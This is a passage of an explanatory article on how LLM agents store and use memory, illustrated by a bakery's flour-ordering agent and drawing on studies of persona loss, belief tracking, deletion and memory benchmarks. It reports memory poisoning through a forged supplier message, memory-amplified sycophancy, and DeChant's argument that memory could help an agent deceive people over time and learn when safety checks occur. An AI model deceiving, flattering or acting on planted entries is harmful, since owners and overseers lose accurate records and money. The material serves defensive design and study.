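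Fraile Navarro then sent the persona either on every turn or only on the first. After 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, the agent received the user's original greeting. It failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the persona was missing and in none of 20 when it was present. More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. A conversation in which a person and the agent discussed many details about Paul could maintain the persona for a while, with no failures in 20 sessions. Putting the persona back into the system prompt restored it in all 10 cases.

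Contradicting the agent, as the user had done in February, restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions but rarely restored the Paul persona. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as the persona, compared with all 17 agents whose persona had been present throughout. These counts use a scoring scheme that was revised after coders disagreed about replies mentioning both names. The original scheme gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

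The experiments cover one model in one kind of software, with the heartbeats squeezed into a short time. The fault is more widespread. Fraile Navarro cites user reports of resumed sessions losing their instructions in OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Paul ran on, and in the coding agents Claude Code and pi. OpenClaw now sends the instructions on every turn by default. Its release notes describe a related problem, in which a failed write during setup could cut short an instruction or identity file. New files now appear only once they are complete, but according to OpenClaw, files truncated earlier still need repair.

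For the bakery, losing a name would be a minor embarrassment, but the same part of the prompt might also hold the rule to check for an existing order before placing another. Losing that rule could lead to a duplicate order. A timer starts the bakery's sessions too.

### BeliefShift: consistency is not sameness

The fifth kind of consistency needs a definition that allows answers to change when the facts do. An agent that answers "Mill A" on both 13 March and 8 April is wrong the second time, because the correct answer has changed by then.

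*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether models can tell a justified change of mind from an unjustified one. The benchmark has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, about health, politics, personal values and products. Between sessions, a user's opinion may stay the same, change because of new evidence, contradict an earlier statement, or come under conversational pressure without new evidence. After each session, the model estimates the user's current opinions, which human annotators have also rated.

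The most useful of the four measures is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = u_{\text{evidence}} - u_{\text{pressure}}.$$

Here $u_{\text{evidence}}$ is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate changes noticeably, and $u_{\text{pressure}}$ is the same share for sessions with pressure alone. A model that revises its estimate in 8 of 10 sessions with evidence and 2 of 10 with pressure alone scores 0.6. A model that never changes its estimate scores 0, as does one that always changes it.

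These are some of the scores when the models could also read five earlier sessions chosen by a search:

| Model | Tracks justified changes | Resists drift | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Myakala and colleagues see a trade-off between following a user's legitimate changes of mind and resisting drift. The top three rows fit this, but across all seven models the two scores rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, so weaker models tend to be worse at both. The trade-off is a difference between a few strong models from 2024 and may not hold in general.

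The drift score's published formula is also flawed. It multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual opinion, so if the user's opinion doesn't change during a session, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate changes. ESI avoids this problem. Because the conversations were written in advance and the models only estimated the user's views, the results don't show any model changing a person's mind.

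Access to earlier sessions raised the score for tracking justified changes by an average of 0.09. The drift score rose by about 0.01, although its formula makes that figure hard to interpret.

The same idea gives a test for the bakery, which is to ask the agent a question in two sessions and check the log for events between them. The agent fails if its answer changed without an event that justifies the change, or stayed the same despite an event that should have changed it. The switch from Mill A to Mill B passes because the message of 17 March explains it. A switch from Mill A to premium flour from Mill C would fail if only an advertisement prompted it.

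### Memory preserves flattery too

An agent needs records to give consistent answers about past orders and to keep its promises. But a memory store also keeps the user's mistakes and opinions, and brings them into conversations where nobody has mentioned them.

Models already tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a stored profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in agreement from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% increase from Claude Sonnet 4. The users' past conversations had much smaller effects, of 12% and 2%. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. *PersistBench* (2026) lists strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise as stored memories that can lead to sycophancy.

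Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the effect to the way programs extract memories. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a question about it. They measured the share of questions that the model had answered correctly without any context but now answered with the user's mistake. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, this share was 5.7% when the model read the conversation directly, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science questions, the share never exceeded 4%.

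The extraction step tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. Suppose the bakery's owner says that flour keeps for ever in a damp cellar, and the agent disagrees. If the program stores only the owner's claim, the agent may rely on it in a later session to plan a year's supply. Mem0's figure fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the correction. True beliefs were equally influential: when the user had been right, stored memories and conversations corrected 72% to 87% of the models' initially wrong answers to moral questions.

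Memory makes answers conform to whatever is in the store, whether or not it is true. Better extraction reduces the harm. Replacing Mem0's memories with summaries that included both speakers lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8% and raised accuracy on a separate memory test from 73.6% to 75.7%. Bensal and colleagues expect such summaries to get worse as histories grow, because their method doesn't reconcile old summaries with new ones.

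A designer does better to store the owner's opinion as an opinion, with its date and the agent's reply beside it, than to warn the model to be careful. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% to 62% of errors with three memory systems occurred after the program had retrieved the relevant memory, so better search alone wouldn't fix them. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised one model's score by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when the full history was in its prompt, but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personal advice. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in all four set-ups.

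### How to start a session

Software for long coding projects already follows a version of this routine. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a first session that creates a start-up script, a version history of the code, and a progress log that later sessions read and update. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, the team also kept a list of features that showed which ones had passed their tests. The list was in JSON, a structured format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text.

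An agent that spends money needs more checks. This is one way to start the session of 27 March:

| Step | What the program does | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions and role | Loads them in full, compares them with a saved copy, and sends them with every model call | The rule against double orders is in the prompt |
| 2. Date and trigger | Takes both from the event that started the session | Friday 27 March, weekly timer |
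| 3. Facts and commitments | Loads those in force today | Mill B, 20 kg, no holiday |
| 4. Recent log | Reads entries since the last session and looks for requests without a response | No order yet this week, and none left half-finished |
| 5. Procedure | Loads the one for this task | Weekly flour order |
| 6. Outside world | Checks anything that may have changed since the last entry | Flour stock, and whether Mill B is taking orders |
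| 7. Older records | Fetches them only if a question needs them, with their dates | The orders to Mill A stay out of the prompt |

The order is a design judgement based on the failures above, not an experimental result. Instructions come first because the model needs them to interpret the rest, and old transcripts come last because the model may imitate them.

Step 1 would have caught the fault that affected Paul, because the system prompt had lost more than a third of its text. Checking that the file exists isn't enough, since it may be truncated. Anthropic's *best practices* explains that Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions at the start of every conversation. A designer who relies on such a file should also inspect the prompt after a resume.

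Step 6 is easy to skip when the store looks complete. *Momento* (2026) tests agents on service tasks that span several sessions. The agents relied too much on the history and didn't check the user's current situation.

The routine can also go out of date. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as its context filled up, and added context resets to compensate. *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this example to warn that the assumptions behind such fixes need to be questioned as models improve. The bakery should therefore repeat its five test questions on a mock ordering site whenever it changes models.

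### When the record and the instructions disagree

When an agent's log and its instructions disagree, which one to rely on depends on whether the question is about the past or what to do next. A log entry is better evidence of what happened, such as which mill sent a confirmation, because editing the instructions can't change past events. For what to do next, the agent should follow the current instruction from the person in charge, which may itself be in the log.

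| Disagreement | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The instructions describe Mill B as the bakery's supplier since January, and the log holds confirmations from Mill A in March | Answer questions about March from the log |
| The instructions name Mill A, and a later message from the owner names Mill B from 24 March | Follow the later message from that date, and ask the owner to approve a correction to the instructions |
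| The instructions name Mill B, and the last three orders went to Mill A | Order from Mill B, because past behaviour isn't an instruction |
| The agent's own notes drop a rule that the instructions contain, and no message from the owner supports the change | Keep the rule and flag the note |
| Two messages from the owner conflict, and their dates don't settle it | Place no order until the owner replies |

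An ordinary program can find several of these conflicts before the model runs. The program should log each decision and the reason for it. Otherwise the same conflict will come up again in the session of 3 April, and the agent may resolve it differently.

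## Protecting the store: false entries, private data and deletion

The routine for starting a session loads whatever the store holds, so it is only as safe as the records themselves. Suppose the agent reads a message that appears to come from Mill B and gives a false bank account number. If the agent saves the number, it may pay the wrong account every Friday, whereas an agent without memory might do so only once. The agent may also repeat private details outside the conversation in which it learned them. If the owner mentions an employee's illness in March, the agent may bring it up with the mill's driver in April.

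### False entries

In their June 2026 survey of persistent state, Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker can do damage by getting a false statement into the store through an untrusted source, if the agent later treats the statement as trustworthy. The attacker doesn't need to control the model or the store, and filtering the current prompt can't undo the damage. Damage can also occur without an attacker. The survey cites work in which routine conversations gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widened the range of things it did unasked.

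The survey reports few success rates for deliberate attacks. Zou's test measured how much recall dropped when a model stored plausible errors as facts. Recall is a poor measure of this danger because one false account number would barely change the score but could still cost the bakery a month's flour money.

### A source for every record

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) stores every item with its origin, its creation time and a pointer to the evidence. When the model answers a question, it may cite only evidence it has opened, and it must decline to answer if it can't support a claim. Zhu and Wu argue that this rules out fabrication, but the software can enforce only that the model opened the record, not that the record supports the claim or is true. The false account number would still have a valid pointer to the message it came from. The owner could later use that pointer to find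 everything else that came from the same message.

Many systems lose the sources of the facts they store. Zhu and Wu, who work for the company behind Agent Zero Memory, compare it with ten other systems. By their account, Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them, and Mastra keeps no sources once it has rewritten its log.

A rewrite can also make a doubtful claim look certain. A model may turn "An email gave a new account for Mill B" into a plain statement of Mill B's account number. Ding and colleagues describe designs that prevent this by tying a record's influence to its original source, however often a model rewrites the record. One of them, MemLineage, blocks actions that trace back to outside sources. That would be too strict for the bakery, whose prices and confirmations all come from the mills' websites. Another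 design stores the evidence first and accepts a fact only after checking it, which takes more storage and time. According to the survey, no benchmark yet measures how much more.

### Limits on reading and writing

Separate stores keep one user's details out of another's sessions. Anthropic lets developers give an agent a read-only shared store and a writable store for each user. However, a lesson learned with one user doesn't reach the others until somebody copies it to the shared store. Separate stores also don't help the sick employee, because the owner and the driver may both talk to the same agent about the same deliveries. Each record therefore needs to be labelled with its purpose as well as the user it belongs to.

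What a source can write to the store depends on which subjects it is reliable about. Mill B's website is a good source for its own prices, but it shouldn't be able to change the bakery's supplier or spending limit. These limits cause delays, since genuine news from a mill has to wait for the owner's approval.

Reviewing every entry would take the owner more time than ordering the flour. It makes more sense to review only entries that change what the agent does, such as a new supplier, account number, permission or procedure. Even then, the owner may start approving changes without reading them.

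Restoring an earlier version of the store removes a false entry that got past these checks, but it also removes every good entry written since, and the program has to store the old versions. Ding and colleagues add that a restored agent may word its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new and makes the same payment twice. A restored store can also bring back details somebody asked the bakery to delete, so the program should keep a list of deletions and apply it again after every restore.

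### One record in several places

Suppose that on Thursday 26 March the owner explains why deliveries have to change. A consolidation and a revision of the ordering procedure then each copy the reason:

```
Log entry 0341: "Flour has to arrive after 10. Ines takes it in
                and has dialysis in the mornings."
Summary:        Ines, who takes deliveries, is a dialysis patient.
Procedure:      Ask for a delivery after 10 (Ines has dialysis).
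```

In April, Ines asks the bakery to delete the medical detail. It is now in the log entry, the summary, the procedure, their embeddings and the backups. It is also in the logged prompt of every session that loaded one of these records. Logging complete prompts helps explain a run, but it also makes it harder to delete every copy of the detail.

Lowering the record's rank in searches or retiring it would leave the text in the store. Deleting only the log entry wouldn't be enough either. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone.

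Searching for "dialysis" and deleting the matches could also miss a sentence such as "Ines is at the hospital until 10". *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives a similar example in which a user wants to remove the fact that they live in Paris. Deleting the two messages that mention the city leaves two later replies that still reveal it. In other examples, ChatGPT and Copilot repeated facts that a user had asked them to forget. These are single conversations, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

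Ohrimenko proposes deleting every reply the model wrote with the unwanted message in its context, then every reply based on those, and so on. If each prompt includes the previous exchange, this rule deletes the whole conversation from that point. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages. For the bakery, the strict rule would delete the model's reply that placed the order of 27 March, because the model had read the note about Ines. The confirmation from Mill B's site would remain because the model didn't write it, so the order would still be on record if the confirmation includes the mill and the quantity.

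### Deleting from a log that never changes

The append-only rule can conflict with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to erasure in Article 17. A designer has several ways out:

| Method | Log entry | Summary and procedure | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with a marker | Shows only that someone deleted an entry, and when | Still contain the detail | Still contain it |
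| Destroy the entry's own encryption key | Unchanged but unreadable | Still contain the detail | The entry is unreadable |
| Destroy a key that later keys depend on | Unchanged but unreadable | Unreadable | All copies are unreadable |
| Rebuild the derived records | Needs one of the methods above | Rewritten without the detail | Old versions remain |

Replacing the detail with a marker is simple and keeps the entries in order, but it breaks the append-only rule. If the detail was in a logged prompt, a replay also builds a different request, whose hash no longer matches the stored response. The program then has to resume from a state saved after that point, with the detail removed from that state too.

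Destroying a key leaves the log's bytes alone. With one key per record, however, the summary and the procedure stay readable. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, solve this by computing the key of each derived record $d$ from the keys of its sources:

$$k_d = H(k_1, \ldots, k_n, r_d).$$

Here $k_1$ to $k_n$ are the keys of everything the model read when it wrote the record, $r_d$ is a secret value for the record itself, and $H$ is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Destroying the key of entry 0341 makes the summary and the procedure unreadable too, even in backups that the program can't find or change.

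To test their system, LinEra, they planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A model with 7 billion weights wrote memories from them, and the program then deleted the messages containing the secrets. The table shows how many secrets a thief with every file and all current keys could still recover, at least in part:

| Method | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
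| A separate key for each record | 67 |
| LinEra, recording only the three likeliest sources | 13 |
| LinEra, recording everything the model read | 0 |

They also tried ordinary deletion in Mem0. After a deletion request, none of its live memories mentioned the three planted secrets, but all three were still in its files. Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. If Zhu and Wu are also right, Mem0 can lose the source of a fact while keeping text that a user asked it to delete.

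### What complete deletion costs

LinEra deletes every memory that might contain the secret, including many that don't contain it. If users delete a random fraction $p$ of messages, a memory based on $f$ messages has about a $(1-p)^f$ chance of surviving. With $p = 0.01$, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has a 37% chance. Summaries that draw on earlier summaries can easily depend on more than 100 messages.

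Ameur and colleagues measured the effect for summaries of whole sessions and for notes on four messages at a time. The answer scores measure how closely the words match those of the correct answer:

| | Session summaries | Four-message notes |
|---|---|---|
| Memories lost after deleting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| After deletion | 13.8 | 30.7 |
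| After rebuilding from the remaining messages | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Short notes are better in every comparison, and rebuilding recovers what the deletion lost. But LinEra can't remove the detail from a model's weights, copies made before the request, or other messages that repeat it. It also leaves the links between records readable, so a thief could see that an entry existed and how many records came from it. Ameur and colleagues argue that an operator could use destroyed keys as evidence of compliance with Article 17, though this is their interpretation, not a court's.

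Rebuilding a record works less well when the deleted record was its only support. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws every summary, saved result and procedure affected by a deletion, then rebuilds what it can and tests it before putting it back into use. In six existing memory systems, 69.8% to 89.6% of the affected records stayed available after a deletion. The method reduced this to zero, but it restored only 22.4% of the records it considered for rebuilding on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Trying to rebuild everything would have restored 24.6% and 5.5%, and used more resources.

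The zero result also depends on a complete account of which records were derived from which. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of these links, 17.7% of affected records stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8% in use. One missing link can hide every record further down the chain. *MemShift* (2026) likewise warns that a log of what a program read only approximates the full set of dependencies needed to withdraw consent.

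At the bakery, a model can rebuild the summary from other messages. The delivery time is harder to keep, because only the deleted message supports "after 10". If the program drops that time, the next delivery may arrive at 7, when nobody is there to receive it. The owner has to enter "deliveries after 10" as a new instruction, this time without the reason.

### DeChant on memory and oversight

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that giving agents a detailed memory of their own actions could make them both safer and more dangerous. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need an accurate history to monitor it and explain its choices. They can also withhold an agent's history from it more easily than general knowledge, which it can look up online.

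Memory could help an agent deceive people over a long period, which requires keeping track of what it has done and what it has told them. It could also help the agent learn when safety checks take place. The agent could retain information that its user wants forgotten, and reuse old episodes in unexpected ways. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later walks into the neighbour's flat to take some, having missed that the owner asked permission.

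The evidence that memory makes agents more deceptive is weak. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad used within one task is very different from a memory that lasts for weeks.

DeChant proposes four principles for agent memory: people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, users should be able to add or delete them, the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. A store of text files largely satisfies the first and third principles.

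The deletion tests show that the second is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Ding and colleagues also note that manual edits can leave a store inconsistent when no program checks them. Users who can delete anything can also delete evidence that they misused the agent. A marker showing who deleted an entry, and when, would preserve some accountability without keeping the content.

DeChant acknowledges that users' control over memories is in tension with the fourth principle, which forbids the agent to alter records so that they stay accurate. MemGPT and the file-based systems that followed it break that principle by design, and the island experiment showed how useful an agent's own notes can be. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent edit its notes but not the event log, so that a person can check the notes against the log.

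### What researchers study

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the memory operations each one deals with, and a work could count under several. Retrieval appears in 269, writing in 200, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. Only 72 deal with authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action. They found no work that reported how often an agent recovered from a corrupted memory, or what resources recovery took.

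They describe these counts as estimates. Most of their searches deliberately looked for work on governing memory, which raised that work's share from about a sixth to a third. A neutral search might therefore have found a larger imbalance, although relevant work may exist under terms they didn't try. The counts cover only research, and some products already offer rollback and redaction.

Their pilot test shows what the imbalance can mean in practice. Seven systems faced nine kinds of trouble, including a deletion request, a withdrawn permission and a false tool result. The test counted duties performed, such as logging a rollback, separately from leaks avoided:

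| System | Duties performed, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| A program written to follow the rules | 15 | 41 |
| Raw text, with any of three ways of selecting it | 7 | 40 |
| Mem0 | 3 | 36 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |

A combined score would overrate a system with no memory, which leaks nothing but also performs no duties. The raw-text systems could detect whether a value had been deleted, but they didn't track which permissions were in force. The pilot used one small model, and the pilot's designers wrote both the cases and the rules, so the scores are weak evidence of how commercial products would perform.

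## Testing whether the memory works

Recording, correcting and protecting an agent's memory is worthwhile only if the memory helps the agent perform better. Developers usually cite scores on two sets of questions, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, as evidence that their memory systems work. High scores show that a system can find facts in old chats, but an agent that can do this may still make mistakes when it acts, such as ordering from the wrong mill.

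### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval ask

LoCoMo has ten artificial conversations, each between two people, and a total of 1,986 questions about them. According to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), the conversations average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens and span up to 32 sessions. One question is how many months passed between a man's adoptions of two pets. Most are simpler, and Shu and colleagues found that only 14.2% need evidence from more than one session. The conversations don't contain answers to 446 of the questions, and the right response to those is to say so.

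LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Each question comes with its own chat history, usually about 115,000 tokens long. The questions cover what the user or the assistant said, the user's preferences, facts spread over several sessions, the timing of events, and facts that have changed. Some questions can't be answered from the history.

Some questions test inference more than memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the example of a LoCoMo question about someone's finances. The expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", although the passage cited as evidence mentions neither wealth nor income.

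### How reliable the grading is

A judge model, often GPT-4o mini, compares each answer with an answer key and marks it right or wrong. Shu and colleagues also had people mark 100 LoCoMo answers, and the judge's marks matched the human marks on 93. The judge passed five answers that people rejected and failed two that they accepted. Scores based on word overlap matched the human marks much less closely.

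The judge accepts vague wrong answers more often than specific ones. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 answerable questions. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name, but passed 62.8% of answers that had the right topic and none of the details. A search that finds the right conversation but misses the fact can therefore be marked correct.

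The audit also found 99 errors in the answer key. One answer specifies a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation includes only the phrase "this beauty", and an image caption describes a red sports car. A system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% if the judge followed the key exactly.

The unanswerable questions are also hard to score. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that a widely used scoring script marks every response to them wrong, because it can't match anything against an empty answer. *The Sleeping Agent* leaves them out of its main score because a system that has lost the relevant text does well on them. Most published results now use only the other 1,540 questions, so they don't show whether an agent would make up a mill when it has no record of one.

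### Scores in late 2026

In August 2026, Zhu and Wu reported 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval for Agent Zero Memory. The LoCoMo score equals 1,441 correct answers out of 1,540, which is exactly the number of questions for which the audit reported no error in the answer key. The match is probably a coincidence, since a lenient judge can accept wrong answers, but it suggests that LoCoMo has little room left to separate the best systems.

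Agent Zero Memory's leads are small. On LongMemEval, it is 0.73 points ahead of the next system, or about four questions in a single run. On LoCoMo, it leads Mem0 by 1.1 points, or 17 questions. Even that may overstate the gap, because weighting Mem0's published category scores by the number of questions in each category gives an overall score of 93.5%, not the reported 92.5%. *Eywa* (2026) adds that LoCoMo has only ten conversations, and errors within one conversation may be related, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

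Zhu and Wu argue that the memory matters more than the model, because eight models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval. But on LoCoMo, their system scored 93.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.1% with GPT-5.4 mini. With Sonnet 5, it also used about 45,800 input tokens per question, more than reading the entire conversation would take.

### Mem0 at 49.7% and at 92.5%

Shu and colleagues measured Mem0 at 49.7% on LoCoMo, far below the 76.7% of a model that read the whole conversation. Zhu and Wu credit Mem0 with 92.5%, a figure that comes from Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026). The tests had little in common beyond the conversations:

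| | Shu and colleagues | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Earlier open-source version | New algorithm of April 2026, on Mem0's managed platform |
| Model | GPT-4.1 mini | A "production-representative" set of models |
| Records retrieved per question | 10 | Up to 200, about 7,000 tokens |
| Questions | 1,986, including the unanswerable ones | 1,540 |
| Judge | Mem0's judging prompts | Mem0's own test code |

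The choice of questions explains very little. Recalculating Shu and colleagues' results for the 1,540 answerable questions gives Mem0 50.5% and full context 83.0%.

Mem0 measured scores of 71.4% for its old algorithm and 92.5% for the new one. If it tested both in the same way, the redesign accounts for about 21 points. Mem0's score for the old algorithm is also about 21 points higher than the recalculated 50.5%. The larger number of records, the models and the managed platform could all contribute to that gap, and no published test separates their effects. Mem0's *Memory Evaluation* warns users of the open-source version not to expect identical numbers.

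The tests of CMI-Mem also gave Mem0 a low score, 51.6%. *ATANT v1.1* lists complaints from May 2025 and January 2026 by users who couldn't reproduce Mem0's published scores.

The instructions for answering and the way answers are judged probably affect scores too. When Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini exactly the right messages, it scored 84.1% on the answerable questions. EverMemOS reached 89% with the same model in its developers' own tests. A memory system can help by working out dates in advance, but it would be surprising if that led to better answers than supplying the correct evidence.

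Mem0's announcement compares the new algorithm with full context on token use but not on accuracy, so the 92.5% doesn't show that the memory is more accurate than giving the model the full history. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites the ConvoMem test, in which full context did better than retrieval for histories of up to about 150 conversations. On BEAM, another set of questions, the new algorithm's score fell from 64.1% with a million tokens of history to 48.6% with ten million. At the larger size, it scored only 20.2% on putting events in order.

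### LongMemEval-V2: the history of an agent's work

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, replaced chats with records of agents using websites, including an online shop and an office system. The 451 questions cover five abilities:

- remembering what pages contain
- knowing how actions change them
- knowing the steps of common tasks
- avoiding recurring pitfalls
- noticing when a question assumes something false about these sites

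The smaller version gives the memory system 100 trajectories totaling 25 million tokens. The larger version has about 500 trajectories totaling 115 million tokens, more than any current model can read at once.

The memory system takes in the trajectories in order and returns at most 200,000 tokens for each question. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then writes every answer, so the differences come from the memory:

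| Memory | Correct, 25M tokens | Correct, 115M tokens | Seconds per question, 115M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Embedding search over excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 25.8 |
| Codex searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 185.8 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 139.9 |

Wu and colleagues designed both AgentRunbooks. AgentRunbook-R searches separate collections of page excerpts, events and notes, while AgentRunbook-C gives the coding agent Codex instructions and tools for searching the stored files. On the larger history, AgentRunbook-C answers only about six more questions correctly than plain Codex, but it is faster. A wait of more than two minutes is acceptable for a weekly flour order but not for a conversation with the bakery's owner.

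Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 mini the trajectories that contained the answers. It got 65.3% right, and 86.3% when they cut the trajectories down to the relevant parts and added notes. Finding the right trajectory is therefore not enough, because a model can still miss the useful page in it.

### MERIT: checking what the agent did

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, introduce MERIT, which grades agents on their actions instead of their answers. The agents work in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, for example, a customer agrees on a partial refund but tells the agent not to issue it yet. The amount may change in a later session. In the last session, the agent has to issue the refund, but the request doesn't state the amount.

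An ordinary program then checks whether the database is in the right state. The change must happen during that last session, because some agents in early trials issued refunds too soon and passed without remembering anything. The program also checks in advance that the agent can't find the amount anywhere except in its memory.

The hardest tasks involve a fact that has changed. The table shows the range of success rates on them across three models and the three kinds of work. The costs are for simpler customer-support tasks with GPT-4.1 mini:

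| Memory | Success after a change | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | $0.00046 |
| All earlier transcripts in the prompt | 100% | $0.00126 |
| Embedding search | 30–95% | $0.00073 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 80–100% | $0.00095 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% | $0.00066 |

Embedding search was both weaker and less predictable. On one set of tasks, three runs with different random seeds had success rates of 45%, 90% and 75%. In the first round of tests, the search put the latest value in the prompt 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. Old and new values often appeared together with nothing to show which was current.

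Overwriting looks good here partly because MERIT never asks for an earlier value.

Combining the fact store with embedding search was clearly not worth the money. It cost $0.00111 per session, more than either part alone, and did worse on changed facts than the fact store did because the search brought back outdated values. Memory also helps little on tasks that don't depend on the past. Agents without it already completed 83% to 100% of those tasks, and reading and writing memory still adds to the cost.

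Mishra and Mishra conclude that putting all the transcripts in the prompt is never economical, since the best alternative gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar. But every kind of memory paid for itself once a completed task was worth a fraction of a cent, so for a flour order, the most reliable method is a better choice than the cheapest. However, MERIT's histories have only four to six sessions, and including every transcript costs more with each new session.

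Claude Opus 4.8 also had failures unrelated to memory, succeeding only 75% of the time even with the full transcript in its prompt. It quoted the right refund amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval first, which may be sensible. Without the full-transcript condition, a tester could have blamed the memory system for these failures.

### Failures to write, keep, find and use

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows single facts through a growing history. It tests 835 facts and false leads about 20 users at up to eight points in time, with questions about the current state, an earlier state and how the state changed. Late in the histories, the retrieval system HippoRAG 2 correctly answered 45.4% of questions about current states and 50.9% about earlier ones, but only 13.4% about how a fact had changed. The best score on questions about change was 19.8%.

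Results also differed between questions about missing facts and questions with false premises. Mem0 declined to answer 99.3% of questions about things nobody had mentioned, but rejected only 14.6% of false premises. In Shu and colleagues' test, Mem0 declined only 8.1% of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. The two tests used different questions and different instructions for answering, and the instructions can affect how often an agent declines as much as its memory does.

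Long and colleagues then replayed 300 questions with a simple embedding search. In 220 cases, the search found the right session but the original answer was wrong. In 21, it missed the session. Their conclusion that using evidence is a much bigger problem than finding it is too strong, because the search covered the original sessions and not what each memory system had stored. If Mem0 had discarded the relevant fact instead of storing it, the case would still count as a failure to use evidence.

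An unrelated paper also called *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds code that records every operation in the memory system and the data passing through it. A model starts from the messages that contain the answer and follows them forward to the first operation that went wrong. On 160 failures that people had already diagnosed, GPT-5.4 identified the type of error in 54.4% of cases and the exact operation in 38.1%. It used about 1.9 million tokens per failure.

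A bakery has few enough records for a person to do this by hand. If the agent gives the wrong mill for 20 March, the cause depends on where the record was lost:

| Failure | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Write | The order is in the event log, but the memory store never had a record of it |
| Keep | The store had the right record, and a later update or consolidation changed or removed it |
| Find | The right record is in the store on 8 April but not in the prompt |
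| Use | The right record is in the prompt, and the answer is still wrong |

The check requires old versions of the store and the complete prompt, so the developer has to start saving both before the test.

### A test plan for the bakery

The tester runs a copy of the system on the mock ordering site under four conditions. In the first, the agent has no memory. In the second, it reads the whole event log, which is the full-context baseline. In the third, it receives exactly the records each task needs from the tester. In the fourth, it uses the memory system. The model, standing instructions and tools stay the same throughout.

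These tasks cover the past, the present and the gaps between them:

| Task | Right result |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the order of 20 March? | Mill A |
| Whom should the bakery order from now? | Mill B |
| Did the agent know that Mill A was closing when it placed that order? | Yes, since 17 March |
| How has the supplier changed since 3 March? | Mill A until 23 March, then Mill B |
| What did the order of 3 April cost? | No order went out, because it was Good Friday |
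| Which mill did the bakery use in January? | There is no record |
| Run the weekly session of 27 March | The mock site holds one order, for 20 kg from Mill B |
| Convert 20 kg to pounds | About 44, with or without memory |

One set of dates and mills isn't enough, so a tester could write 20 variants with different names, dates and quantities, and run each five times. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on the difference between success rates of 80% and 90% is about 10 points if the runs are independent. Runs of the same variant tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

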